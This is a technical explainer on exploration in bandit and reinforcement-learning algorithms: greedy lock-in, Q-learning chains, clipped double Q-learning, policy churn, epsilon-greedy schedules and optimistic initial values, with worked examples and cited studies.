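Bastani and colleagues simulated two-action problems 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds each. Greedy had the lowest regret when the contexts were diverse, ahead of versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. When they added an intercept, greedy's average regret grew in proportion to time. They also tested Greedy-First, which starts greedy and switches to an algorithm with forced exploration if the data for any action stop gaining enough variety. It had the lowest regret in the problems with an intercept, although it switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one version and 139 in another. Greedy did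 well in most runs, but a minority of bad runs raised its average regret.

Greedy did well on two of four medical datasets and got stuck on a third, which used recordings of fetal heart rate. In the fourth, the task was to choose a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Greedy had the lowest regret there even though it never chose the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, and learning when to give it added more regret than it prevented over the number of patients available. With more patients, the exploring algorithms would eventually have overtaken greedy.

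Random variation can help even when the contexts are unfavourable. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the contexts and then added random noise to them. Slivkins and colleagues report that the greedy algorithm's regret is then at most of order √T/σ, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With less noise, the learner explores less by accident and the bound is higher.

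Researchers disagree about how often real problems meet such conditions. Jedor and colleagues doubted that contexts are diverse enough in many practical cases, and looked for another reason a greedy learner might work.

### Many actions

A greedy learner can recover without exploring if it has many good actions to choose from. Suppose it has the safe action and m independent copies of the risky one, whose estimates all start at 0.5 or higher. It locks in to the safe action only if it drops every copy, so the lock-in probability falls from 3/7 for a single risky action to (3/7)ᵐ for m copies. This is 18% with two copies and 1.4% with five.

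Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, develop this idea for k actions whose true values come from a distribution such as the uniform one between 0 and 1, focusing on cases where k is at least √T. The greedy learner tries every action once. Many of the good actions then drop out after unlucky rewards, but if there are enough of them, at least one probably keeps a high average throughout. If rewards are 0 or 1 and an action's value is within a small distance δ of 1, its average has at least a 20% chance of never falling below 1 − 2δ.

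The learner loses little because it settles on an action nearly as good as the best one. This is not strictly recovery, since the learner may well abandon the best action forever.

For rewards of 0 or 1, greedy's regret with k actions over T rounds is at most of order max(k, T/k), up to logarithmic factors. The k comes from trying every action, and the T/k from settling on an action slightly below the best. When k = √T, both terms equal √T, which is the best possible rate. With more than √T actions, the learner can pick √T of them at random and ignore the rest. For other rewards, the proven rates for greedy on a random subset are weaker: T^(2/3) for Gaussian noise and T^(3/4) for a broader class. These results don't help a greedy learner with a fixed number of actions, because T/k then grows in proportion to T.

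Jedor and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on a distribution of true values. For any ε > 0, the greedy learner's regret is at most

T exp(−N_ε ε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + ΣΔₖ,

where N_ε is the number of actions within ε of the best and ΣΔₖ is the cost of trying each of the K actions once. The first term covers the runs in which every one of those N_ε good actions at some point has an average more than ε below its true value. More good actions make such runs rarer. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy on a suitably sized random subset has regret of order T^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors. That is slower growth than T but well short of the best possible √T.

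In simulations, greedy does better than these rates suggest. Bayati and colleagues ran a contextual problem with 300 actions for 8,000 rounds, using features from a letter-recognition dataset as the contexts. Greedy on a random subset of actions had lower average regret than the UCB and Thompson sampling methods they tested, with or without subsets. Greedy did much worse when they cut the number of actions to eight. Jedor and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with 2,000 actions and 5,000 rounds, in which 64 actions gave a reward 90% of the time and the rest at most 50%. Greedy on a subset again beat the specialised algorithms. But choosing the subset's size required knowing how common the best actions were, which a learner may not know in practice.

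### A test on more than 500 datasets

In the largest comparison, *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) turned more than 500 classification datasets into contextual bandit problems. The learner sees an example's features, picks a label, and finds out only whether that label was right. For each pair of algorithms, they counted the datasets on which one did significantly better than the other.

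The comparisons used two codings of costs, either 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithms' settings were either mostly fixed in advance (330 datasets) or chosen with hindsight for each dataset (530 datasets). The table gives greedy's significant wins minus its significant losses.

| Greedy against | −1/0, fixed | 0/1, fixed | −1/0, tuned | 0/1, tuned |
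|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB, a confidence-bound method | −7 | −64 | −30 | −124 |
| Cover-NU, which keeps a varied set of policies | +10 | −17 | −93 | −150 |
| Bagging, which approximates Thompson sampling | +50 | +36 | −22 | −75 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 | +5 |

With fixed settings and the −1/0 coding, greedy is a close second to RegCB. With tuned settings, it loses to every other algorithm except epsilon-greedy, possibly because it has fewer settings to tune. Bastani and colleagues cite an early version of this work as finding that greedy beat a wide range of algorithms on more than 400 datasets, a much stronger result than these counts support.

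Bietti and colleagues suggest that the −1/0 coding helps partly because it starts the learner's estimates near the loss for a wrong answer, which is a good first guess when most early answers are wrong. They also warn that pessimistic starting estimates can hurt early exploration on some problems, particularly for greedy and RegCB. Greedy did best on easy data. On 13 large datasets where ordinary supervised learning made few errors, it had more statistically significant wins than losses against all four rivals.

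Bietti and colleagues think the greedy learner's good results may come from varied contexts, helped somewhat by random tie-breaking and noise in learning. Their datasets fit that explanation, since every example has its own features and 404 of the 525 ordinary classification datasets have only two labels. The comparison is good evidence about contextual problems like these, but it is much less relevant to a bandit like the safe-and-risky example, where every round looks the same.

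## Lock-in in Q-learning, where actions have delayed effects

In a bandit, the learner can go back to an abandoned action at any time. When actions also affect which state comes next, underestimating an action in one state can keep the learner from reaching the states where it would discover the mistake.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is a standard method for learning action values in problems with states. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates one entry in its table:

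Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)).

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The update is the same as the bandit update, except that the target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′) instead of the reward alone. If the episode ends, the target is just r.

A related method, Sarsa, uses the estimate for the action the learner takes next instead of the highest estimate. Sarsa therefore learns the value of the behaviour that produces its data (Yasui, 2020, *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*).

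*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that Q-learning converges to the true optimal values in a problem with finitely many states and actions, under suitable conditions on exploration and step sizes. The exploration condition requires the learner to keep taking every action in every state, which a greedy learner does not do.

### How a low value spreads along a chain

The choice between the safe and risky actions now comes at the end of a chain of three states, and every episode starts in state 1. In each state, the learner can take the safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. In states 1 and 2, it can instead move to the next state for no reward. In state 3, the alternative is the risky action, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 and ends the episode either way.

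With γ = 0.9, the true value is 0.7 for the risky action, 0.63 for moving on from state 2 and 0.567 for moving on from state 1. The best plan is to move on twice and then take the risky action.

Suppose that every estimate starts at its true value, that α = 0.5, and that the risky action yields 0 on its first try. The table shows the estimates after each episode.

| Episode | What the learner does | Q(1, move on) | Q(2, move on) | Q(3, risky) |
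|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.567 | 0.630 | 0.70 |
| 1 | moves on twice, risky action pays 0 | 0.567 | 0.630 | 0.35 |
| 2 | moves on twice, safe action | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.35 |
| 3 | moves on twice, safe action | 0.527 | 0.495 | 0.35 |
| 4 | moves on once, safe action | 0.488 | 0.495 | 0.35 |
| 5 and later | safe action in state 1 | 0.488 | 0.495 | 0.35 |

The only bad luck in this example is the unlucky reward, after which the risky action's estimate stays at 0.35. In episode 2, the best estimate in state 3 is the safe action's 0.5, so the target for moving on from state 2 is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The lower estimate in state 2 then lowers the target for state 1. From episode 5 the learner never leaves state 1, so it cannot learn what the other two states are worth.

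A step size of 0.5 is large, so a single failure is enough here. With α = 0.1, the risky action's estimate would fall from 0.7 to below 0.5 only after four failures in a row.

The maximum in the update limits how low the values passed back can be. Once the learner prefers the safe action in state 3, the values of earlier states are based on 0.5, whether the frozen estimate is 0.35 or 0.

Delay also makes the learner more sensitive to small errors. An estimate of 0.6 for the risky action is high enough for the learner to take it in state 3. But discounted over two steps, 0.6 becomes 0.486, which is less than the reward for the safe action in state 1. If the estimates in states 1 and 2 adjust to reflect the 0.6 estimate, the learner stops leaving state 1. The risky action's estimate then stays at 0.6, even though it is still the highest in state 3.

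Corrections do not spread back in the same way. Suppose an engineer starts some extra episodes in state 3 and makes the learner take the risky action until its estimate returns to 0.7. In ordinary episodes the learner still takes the safe action in state 1, because Q(1, move on) is still 0.488. Forcing it to move on from state 1 once would lower Q(1, move on) towards 0.45, because the best estimate in state 2 is 0.5. The learner first has to raise the estimate in state 2 by moving on from there. Under random exploration, these steps happen only by chance, and they become less likely as the chain gets longer.

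### Other sources of low estimates

Low starting values can cause the same failure, as they can in a bandit, and in Q-learning one low value along the path is enough. Suppose Q(1, move on) and Q(3, risky) both start at 1, but Q(2, move on) starts at 0. The learner moves on from state 1 and takes the safe action in state 2. Over four such episodes, Q(1, move on) falls from 1 to 0.725, 0.588, 0.519 and 0.484. The learner then stays in state 1, having never reached state 3.

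Q-learning can also underestimate an action for a reason that doesn't arise in a simple bandit. The estimate may be accurate for the way the learner currently behaves, but lower than what the action would be worth if the learner made better choices afterwards. If the learner still takes the safe action in state 3, for example, moving on from state 2 really is worth only 0.45. Similarly, a chess beginner may give up a sound opening after losing several games because of poor endgames. The beginner's low opinion of the opening remains even if their endgames later improve.

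Sarsa is directly vulnerable to this problem because it learns the value of its current behaviour. Q-learning uses the highest estimated action value in the next state, which helps if the learner already has a good estimate for a better action there, but early in training it often has none.

Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, describe a related "chicken-and-egg" problem. To improve a policy safely, a learner needs accurate values in the states the new policy will visit. Many algorithms therefore make only small changes to the policy, which keep the learner in states where its estimates are already considered reliable.

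### Clipped double Q-learning

The maximum can also make estimates too high. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Each estimate is right on average, but at least one is 0.6 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.55. The update passes this excess back to earlier states. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes how Double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, reduces the bias by separating the choice of the next action from the estimate of its value.

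Clipped double Q-learning is more pessimistic. It trains two networks, called critics, from different initial weights, and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)),

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. Two widely used algorithms for continuous actions such as motor forces, TD3 and SAC, work this way.

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) show in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* that the minimum of the two critics' estimates acts as an approximate lower confidence bound. The minimum equals the average of the two estimates minus half the gap between them, and half the gap is their standard deviation. Taking the minimum therefore penalises an action when the critics disagree about it.

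Suppose both critics estimate the value of a familiar action at 0.5. An unfamiliar action is truly worth 0.7, and the critics' estimates for it are 0.9 and 0.45. Their average, 0.675, would favour the unfamiliar action, but the learner uses the minimum, 0.45, which ranks it below the familiar one. If the learner therefore avoids the unfamiliar action, it collects no data that would bring the two estimates closer together. Pessimism had the same effect on the bandit learners that Banihashem and colleagues studied.

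Ciosek and colleagues call the resulting failure pessimistic underexploration. In TD3 and SAC, a separate network called the actor chooses actions and is trained to maximise the lower bound. If the bound has a false peak, the actor's choices move towards it and cluster there. The actor then rarely tries the distant actions that would reveal the error. SAC also rewards the actor for staying random, which keeps the spread of its choices above zero, but Ciosek and colleagues argue that this does not solve the underlying problem.

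As direct evidence, they plotted the critics' lower bound and the policy in six randomly sampled states from SAC's training on a simulated four-legged robot, and identified one state as an example of the problem. This shows that the problem can occur in practice, but not how often. In a separate test, exploring with an upper bound instead of the lower one improved learning on a simulated humanoid and made little or no difference on the other tasks.

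*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) conjectures that correcting overestimation may reduce exploration, but may also increase it by penalising uncertain, low-value actions less. It concludes that the overall effect is hard to predict.

A learner can also use disagreement between its critics to act more randomly. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) do this in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* to make separate training runs produce similar policies. In 18 control tasks, their method reduced the differences between runs by two orders of magnitude without lowering performance, though it needed somewhat more data. But it measures disagreement only on actions drawn from the current policy, so uncertainty about an action the policy almost never takes has little influence.

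### What neural networks change

Unlike a table, a deep Q-network (DQN) computes all its estimates from shared weights, so training it on one action also changes its estimates for the others.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for this side effect. When the network trains on action a in state s, its estimate for another pair (s̄, ā) changes by about

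α × k × δ,

where δ is the gap between the target and the current estimate of Q(s,a). The factor k measures how far the two estimates depend on the same weights: it is the dot product of their gradients. In a table, k is zero for any two different entries.

Suppose k is 1 for the safe action with itself and 0.6 for the safe action with the risky one. An update that lowers the safe action's estimate by 0.05 then lowers the risky action's by about 0.03, which narrows the gap between them by 0.02. The risky action's estimate changes without any new evidence about that action, and other updates could just as easily widen the gap. But if such shifts make the risky action's estimate the highest, the learner takes that action and observes its actual reward.

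DQN also stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, so some corrections can spread back along a chain. If the estimate for state 3 rises, the target for a stored move from state 2 to state 3 rises too, and the learner can update its estimate for that move without making it again. But the learner cannot find out from stored experience what reward an abandoned action would give if tried again.

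### Policy churn as exploration

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often these side effects change a network's greedy choices. They trained two quite different learners, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. They compared the greedy actions before and after each update in states from the learner's stored experience.

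A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. A DoubleDQN update uses only 32 stored transitions, so most of these changes were in states outside the batch. At a rate of about 10%, ten million updates would change the greedy action in the average state a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

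They compared four versions of DoubleDQN to find out whether churn helps exploration. The standard version took a random action 1% of the time. The second stopped taking random actions after the first 2% of training, and still learned well in many games. The third kept the random actions but chose its greedy actions with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. This removed most of the churn from its behaviour and sometimes reduced performance. The fourth had neither random actions nor rapid churn, and its performance often collapsed.

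The fourth version is most like a greedy learner with a table, because its policy stays fixed for long periods. The second version shows that a network can follow the greedy rule at every step and still try many different actions, although the random actions at the start of training may have helped.

Much less churn would probably be enough, since the learner kept most of the exploration benefit when the copy that chose the actions was refreshed at least every 1,000 updates or so.

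Churn stayed high when Schaul and colleagues held the training data fixed and when they replaced the moving targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply when they switched from deep learning to a linear model. They attribute this to noisy updates, which in a deep network can affect every state and action at once.

Churn does not reliably protect against lock-in, because it probably favours actions whose estimates are already close to the highest. A badly underestimated action may wait much longer for another try than a slightly underestimated one. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that random actions can help a learner get unstuck in some settings.

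Later experiments also give mixed results. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a neural Q-learner balancing a pole on a cart learned about as fast with no random actions as with 10% random actions, at least when extra rewards guided it. *StaQ* (2025) tests a method that already samples its actions at random. It finds that additional random exploration is important in the games Breakout and Seaquest but matters less in other tasks.

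*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a double DQN with almost no churn. It was learning to choose settings for an optimisation algorithm, but its greedy policy barely changed from the start and it became trapped in poor policies. A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), reports that raising the rate of random actions to between 20% and 50% hardly affected how much the policy changed. Rescaling the rewards did produce the expected early changes, so whether a network churns can depend on the size of the rewards.

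Other researchers treat churn mainly as a fault. When Tang and Berseth penalized changes to estimates outside the training batch, DoubleDQN learned faster and scored higher on a set of simplified Atari games. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that churn gets worse as networks lose their ability to learn new tasks, and that reducing it helps preserve this ability (*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, 2025). These results are compatible with churn helping exploration, because the penalty reduces churn without eliminating it, and Schaul and colleagues had found that DoubleDQN produces far more than exploration needs.

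### Settling on a worse policy while still trying every action

A bandit learner that keeps trying every action will eventually learn the value of each one, provided its estimates are running averages. When rewards are delayed, continuing to try every action is not always enough. In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) construct problems in which a learner tries every action in every state indefinitely and still settles on a suboptimal policy.

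Monte Carlo control updates its estimates after each episode ends, moving them towards the total discounted reward that followed each action. With exploring starts, each episode begins with a randomly drawn state and action, and the probability of drawing any given pair never falls below a fixed positive minimum. After that first action, the learner acts greedily. Sutton and Barto, in their standard textbook, called the convergence of this method "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning".

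The simpler counterexample has three states. In each, the learner can move, for a reward of 1, or stay, for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and after every action the episode ends with probability 0.1. The best policy is always to move, which has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.26. The learner keeps a running average as its estimate for each state-action pair, and updates only the estimate for the pair that began the episode. In 99.6% of simulated runs, the estimates for both actions in every state converged to about 1.615.

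The cause is a difference in step sizes. A tenth of the episodes start from a uniformly random pair. The rest start from a pair chosen by a rule that depends on the learner's current policy, and while that policy is poor, more of these episodes start with moving than with staying. The running averages for moving therefore include more data, so their step sizes are smaller and they change more slowly.

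Suppose that in one state the learner has updated its estimate for moving 2,000 times and its estimate for staying 1,000 times, and both estimates are 1.615. Chance then makes the greedy policy optimal, so all starts become uniform. Moving is now worth 5.26, and staying once before moving is worth 4.26. One more update of each raises the estimate for moving by about (5.26 − 1.615)/2,000 = 0.0018 and the estimate for staying by about (4.26 − 1.615)/1,000 = 0.0026. Staying now has the higher estimate, so the learner leaves the optimal policy before its estimates reach the true values.

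This learner's estimates are low because most of its returns come from episodes in which it behaved poorly after the first action. More data would correct a frozen estimate, but this learner already has unlimited data on every action.

Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that a change in step size fixes this version. The learner divides a common step size by the probability of starting with the chosen action, given the starting state. The steps are then larger for rarer actions, which makes up for less frequent updates. The learner needs to know only the probabilities of the actions within each state. This is practical even in chess, which has an enormous number of possible positions but few legal moves in each.

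A second counterexample, with 13 states, covers the more common version of the method, which updates every state-action pair the first time it occurs in an episode. With average updates in place of the random ones, the learner cycles through 26 inferior policies, and its estimates approach 1.971 instead of the optimal 2.050. The evidence for the actual random process comes from 40,000 simulations that Oliviers and Vinnicombe ran for a billion steps each, starting as if the learner already had thousands of observations of each action. Their fitted formula gives an escape rate of about 19% with 3,000 prior observations of staying in each state, and about 0.01% with 12,000. They continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped.

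Both examples rely on starting rules designed to respond to the learner's current estimates and steer it back towards the cycle. Earlier work had proved that the simpler version finds the best policy if every pair is equally likely to start an episode and all updates use a common step size. The counterexamples show that exploring starts alone do not guarantee that the simpler version finds the best policy, but they do not show that this failure is common in practice.

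## Random exploration with epsilon-greedy

The simplest protection against lock-in is to make the learner sometimes act at random. In the version in MIT's notes, an epsilon-greedy learner with K actions will, with probability ε, choose one uniformly at random, and otherwise follow the greedy rule.

The random draw can also pick the greedy action, so each other action is chosen with probability exactly ε/K in each round. This probability does not depend on the estimates, so an action whose estimate froze at 0 is as likely to be explored as one whose estimate is just below the highest. In an endless run, every action is tried infinitely many times, so in a bandit the running averages converge to the true values. An epsilon-greedy learner can still stop favoring the best action after some bad luck, but it eventually returns to it.

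### How long recovery takes

Suppose that ε is 0.1 in the safe-and-risky example and that the risky action has had one more failure than successes. The greedy choice is now the safe action, so the learner tries the risky one with probability 0.05, or about once every 20 rounds. Each try reduces the gap between failures and successes by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so closing the gap takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 tries on average, or about 50 rounds. The risky action then becomes the greedy choice again, because the learner breaks ties in its favor.

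The delay varies a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 79 rounds, because a failed try puts the risky action further behind. Smaller gaps also take longer to correct. If the risky action paid 1 with probability 0.55, the average gain would be 0.1 per try and recovery would take 200 rounds.

After recovery, the learner still takes the safe action in 5% of rounds and loses 0.2 each time, an average of 0.01 per round for as long as it runs. Its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is about 17, compared with 86 for the greedy learner. Of that 17, 10 comes from these random choices and the rest from delays. Over a million rounds, epsilon-greedy loses about 10,000 on average and the greedy learner about 86,000, so regret still grows in proportion to time for both.

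A smaller ε reduces the steady loss but makes recovery slower. For this example, expected regret over T rounds is roughly

0.1εT + 0.75(1 − ε)/ε,

where the second term is the cost of the delays. The best ε is about 0.09 for 1,000 rounds and about 0.009 for 100,000. Since longer runs call for less exploration, an obvious idea is to let ε fall as the run goes on.

### Letting epsilon decay

If ε falls too fast, lock-in returns. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) call a learner "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if it keeps trying every action in every state it keeps visiting, while its probability of acting greedily goes to 1. By a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the learner is certain to try an action infinitely often if the probabilities of trying it add up to infinity. If the sum is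 finite, the tries eventually stop. An ε of order 1/t is therefore large enough, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but 1/t² is too small, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

Suppose the risky action fails in round 1. With ε = 1/t², the learner picks it at random in round t with probability 1/(2t²), and the probability that it never tries the action again is

(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/18)(1 − 1/32)… ≈ 0.72.

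With ε = 1/t, the probability that the learner has not tried the risky action again shrinks to zero. It is about 11% after 100 rounds and 1% after 10,000. The learner is therefore certain to try the action again eventually, but the probability falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite.

For low regret, then, ε has to be a large enough multiple of 1/t. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse the schedule

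εₙ = min(1, cK/(d²n)),

where n is the round, c is a constant and d is a positive number no larger than the gap between the best action and the second best. If c is above 5, the probability of choosing a given inferior action in round n is at most of order c/(d²n). Adding this up over the rounds gives regret that grows with the logarithm of time, which Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 to be the slowest growth possible in general.

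The schedule includes d² because small gaps need more data. By round n, it has given each action about (c/d²) ln n random tries. The probability that an average of m rewards is off by more than half the gap Δ is at most of order exp(−Δ²m/2). With that many tries, this probability falls faster than 1/n, so mistaken greedy choices become rarer than random ones.

In the safe-and-risky example, with d = 0.2 and c = 6, the learner chooses purely at random for 300 rounds and then uses ε = 300/n. Its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is about 66, worse than the 17 for a constant ε of 0.1. Over a million rounds, its expected regret is about 270, compared with 10,000 for the constant ε.

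But the designer has to know a lower bound on the gap in advance. If that bound is 0.05, the learner has to start with 4,800 random rounds. If the assumed bound is larger than the true gap, the guarantee no longer holds. Auer and colleagues ran into this tuning problem when they simulated seven bandits with two or ten actions over 100,000 rounds. The schedule almost always did best when they used the true gap and tuned c for each problem. No single c worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance fell off quickly when c was badly chosen.

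Slower decay of ε is less likely to leave an action underexplored, but the extra exploration adds regret. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) proves that if ε falls as 1/t^(1−α), for α between 0 and 1, regret grows at least as fast as T^α. With ε of order 1/√t, for example, regret grows at least as fast as √T.

Decaying ε also makes the learner slower to notice when rewards change, as Singh and colleagues point out. A constant ε keeps it more adaptable, but *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that if the best action changes once during the run, the worst-case regret is at least T/8 for every constant ε. Raising ε shortens the time the learner spends on the formerly best action but adds random choices throughout the rest of the run.

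### Exploring without regard to uncertainty

Epsilon-greedy gives a thoroughly tested action as many random tries as one the learner has hardly touched. In the safe-and-risky example, once the risky action is ahead, every exploratory departure selects the safe action, whose value the learner already knows, so the loss of 0.01 per round yields no information. This wasted exploration grows with the number of poor actions. Auer and colleagues found that even a well-tuned schedule performed poorly on some ten-action problems because it explored all the inferior actions equally.

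Poole and Mackworth, in *Exploration and Exploitation*, suggest softmax selection to concentrate on promising actions. The learner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. This spends fewer tries on bad actions but gives less protection against lock-in. At a temperature of 0.1, a risky action with an estimate of 0 is tried about once in 150 rounds, compared with once in 20 under epsilon-greedy. Softmax neglects an action that looks bad even when bad luck caused the low estimate. It also doesn't account for how many tries each estimate is based on.

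### Rewards that need several actions in a row

When actions have delayed effects, one random action may not be enough to reveal a mistake. A learner that prefers the safe action in all three states of the earlier chain needs three random choices in a row to try the risky action, which at ε = 0.1 happens in one episode out of 8,000. In general, any particular sequence of k exploratory actions has probability (ε/K)ᵏ, where K is the number of actions to choose from (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020, *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*). With two actions and ε = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence of ten is about one in ten trillion.

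Raising ε is of limited help when the reward depends on a long sequence of specific actions. A standard test called DeepSea has two actions in each state, and only one sequence of H actions leads to the reward. Osband (2026) notes in *Delightful Exploration* that epsilon-greedy needs on the order of 2^H episodes to find that sequence by chance, which is about a million episodes for H = 20 and a million billion for H = 50.

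How bad the problem is depends on the rewards along the way. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) compares three versions of a grid in which the learner has 13 steps, just enough to walk from the start to a goal.

- **Reward only at the goal.** Epsilon-greedy needs on the order of K¹³ episodes. If there are four possible moves, this is about 67 million.
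- **Small rewards along the right path.** The learner only has to find the next "breadcrumb", so the exponent drops from 13 to the number of steps between breadcrumbs.
- **Small rewards along a wrong path.** The learner follows the trail into a corner and gets stuck there. Finding the goal would again take exponentially many episodes.

In the third version, the learner keeps trying every action, so in theory it will escape, but on any realistic budget it stays locked in. Dann and colleagues prove a general regret bound that reflects the same difficulty. For 13-step episodes in the worst case, with ε tuned to the run length T, the bound grows as T^(14/15) up to logarithmic factors, barely slower than T. In a contextual bandit, where actions do not affect what comes next, changing a single action is enough to reveal a better choice, and the bound improves to T^(2/3).

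Random actions can also change which action is best. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the learner makes no random choices afterwards. If half its choices are random, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, because the first action leads to a state where a random mistake loses a lot of reward. Sarsa, which learns the value of its own behaviour, would come to prefer the second action under that much exploration. Q-learning would still rank the first one higher, since its target uses the value of the greedy choice in the next state.

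Dabney and colleagues propose a small change that makes long sequences more likely. When their learner explores, it picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, where n is drawn with probability proportional to 1/n². Most repeats are short, but about 6% last ten steps or more. If the reward lies ten steps away in a constant direction and ε is 0.1, the learner has about one chance in 300 of beginning a long enough repeat toward it from the starting state, instead of one in ten trillion.

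On 57 Atari games, using εz-greedy with the R2D2 learner raised the median score from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level and lowered the measure of how far the learner fell short of humans from 0.102 to 0.077. Another method, which rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar states, often did better on the games where exploration is hardest, but its median over all the games was 11.1 times the human level.

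Repeating an action helps because actions in these games tend to have the same effect from one state to the next. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in a maze that turns every few steps, or in a grid full of obstacles that end the episode. An agent can also waste thousands of steps walking into a wall during a long repeat.

### Current practice

Epsilon-greedy remains common among value-based learners. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), deep Q-networks usually start with ε at 1 and reduce it to a small value such as 0.05. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, a streamlined deep Q-learner that also explores with epsilon-greedy. In the Atari experiments of *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PQN's ε falls from 1 to 0.001 over the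 first tenth of training and then stays there.

These schedules stop at a floor instead of shrinking towards zero, so the random choices never end. That matters little if the designer wants a good final policy and can switch exploration off after training. But an ε of 0.001 means one random choice in a thousand, far too few to produce a long sequence of them by chance. For most of such a run, policy churn probably causes more of the exploration than epsilon does.

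Recommendation services also use epsilon-greedy, showing random items to a fixed share of their users. Che, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, write that engineers usually set this share ad hoc, because the rates from bandit theory depend on unknown gaps between the items' expected rewards. A new film may also have only a week or two to attract viewers, and the service may update its model just once a day. The paper's method assumes a probability distribution over how much users will like each item, computes the exploration schedule with the lowest expected regret, and recomputes it after every batch of data. In some of the paper's short-run tests, random exploration on a well-chosen schedule beat a batched form of Thompson sampling.

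Osband says epsilon-greedy has survived in large systems because it follows the existing policy most of the time, which limits disruption. His proposed replacement keeps that structure but explores only actions that pass a test. When the rest of the policy is greedy, an action passes at the settings he used if its expected improvement over the current favourite is at least 0.01. Expected improvement is an average over the learner's beliefs, with the improvement counted as zero wherever the action's value is below the favourite's.

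In the safe-and-risky example, the safe action never qualifies for exploration while the risky one is ahead, so the steady loss of 0.01 per round disappears. Suppose the learner initially treats every success probability as equally likely. The risky action's expected improvement is about 0.042 after one failure and 0.016 after two, which is enough for the learner to keep exploring it. After three failures it is 0.006, which is too low, and the learner never tries the action again. At least 2.7% of runs therefore end in permanent lock-in. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε avoids this risk because it continues to explore even actions that look hopeless.

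## Optimistic initial values and upper confidence bounds

Epsilon-greedy picks its exploratory actions at random, regardless of what the learner already knows. Optimistic methods still take whichever action looks best, but they rate actions higher than the data support, and they raise the least-tried actions the most. This works because a greedy learner corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Optimistic initial values add the optimism once, at the start, and its effect fades as the learner gathers data. Upper confidence bounds keep increasing the bonus on an action for as long as the learner doesn't choose it.

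### Starting every estimate high

When every action's estimate starts above any plausible reward, the first action the learner tries yields less reward than estimated. Its estimate then falls, leaving another action with the highest estimate.

A standard textbook test of optimistic initial values uses 2,000 randomly generated bandits with ten actions. The true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rewards vary around them with variance 1. One learner starts every estimate at 5 and always acts greedily. The other starts every estimate at 0 and uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. Both use a constant step size of 0.1 and run for 1,000 rounds. The optimistic learner does worse at first because it explores more. It later overtakes the epsilon-greedy learner because its exploration fades, while the epsilon-greedy learner keeps making random choices.

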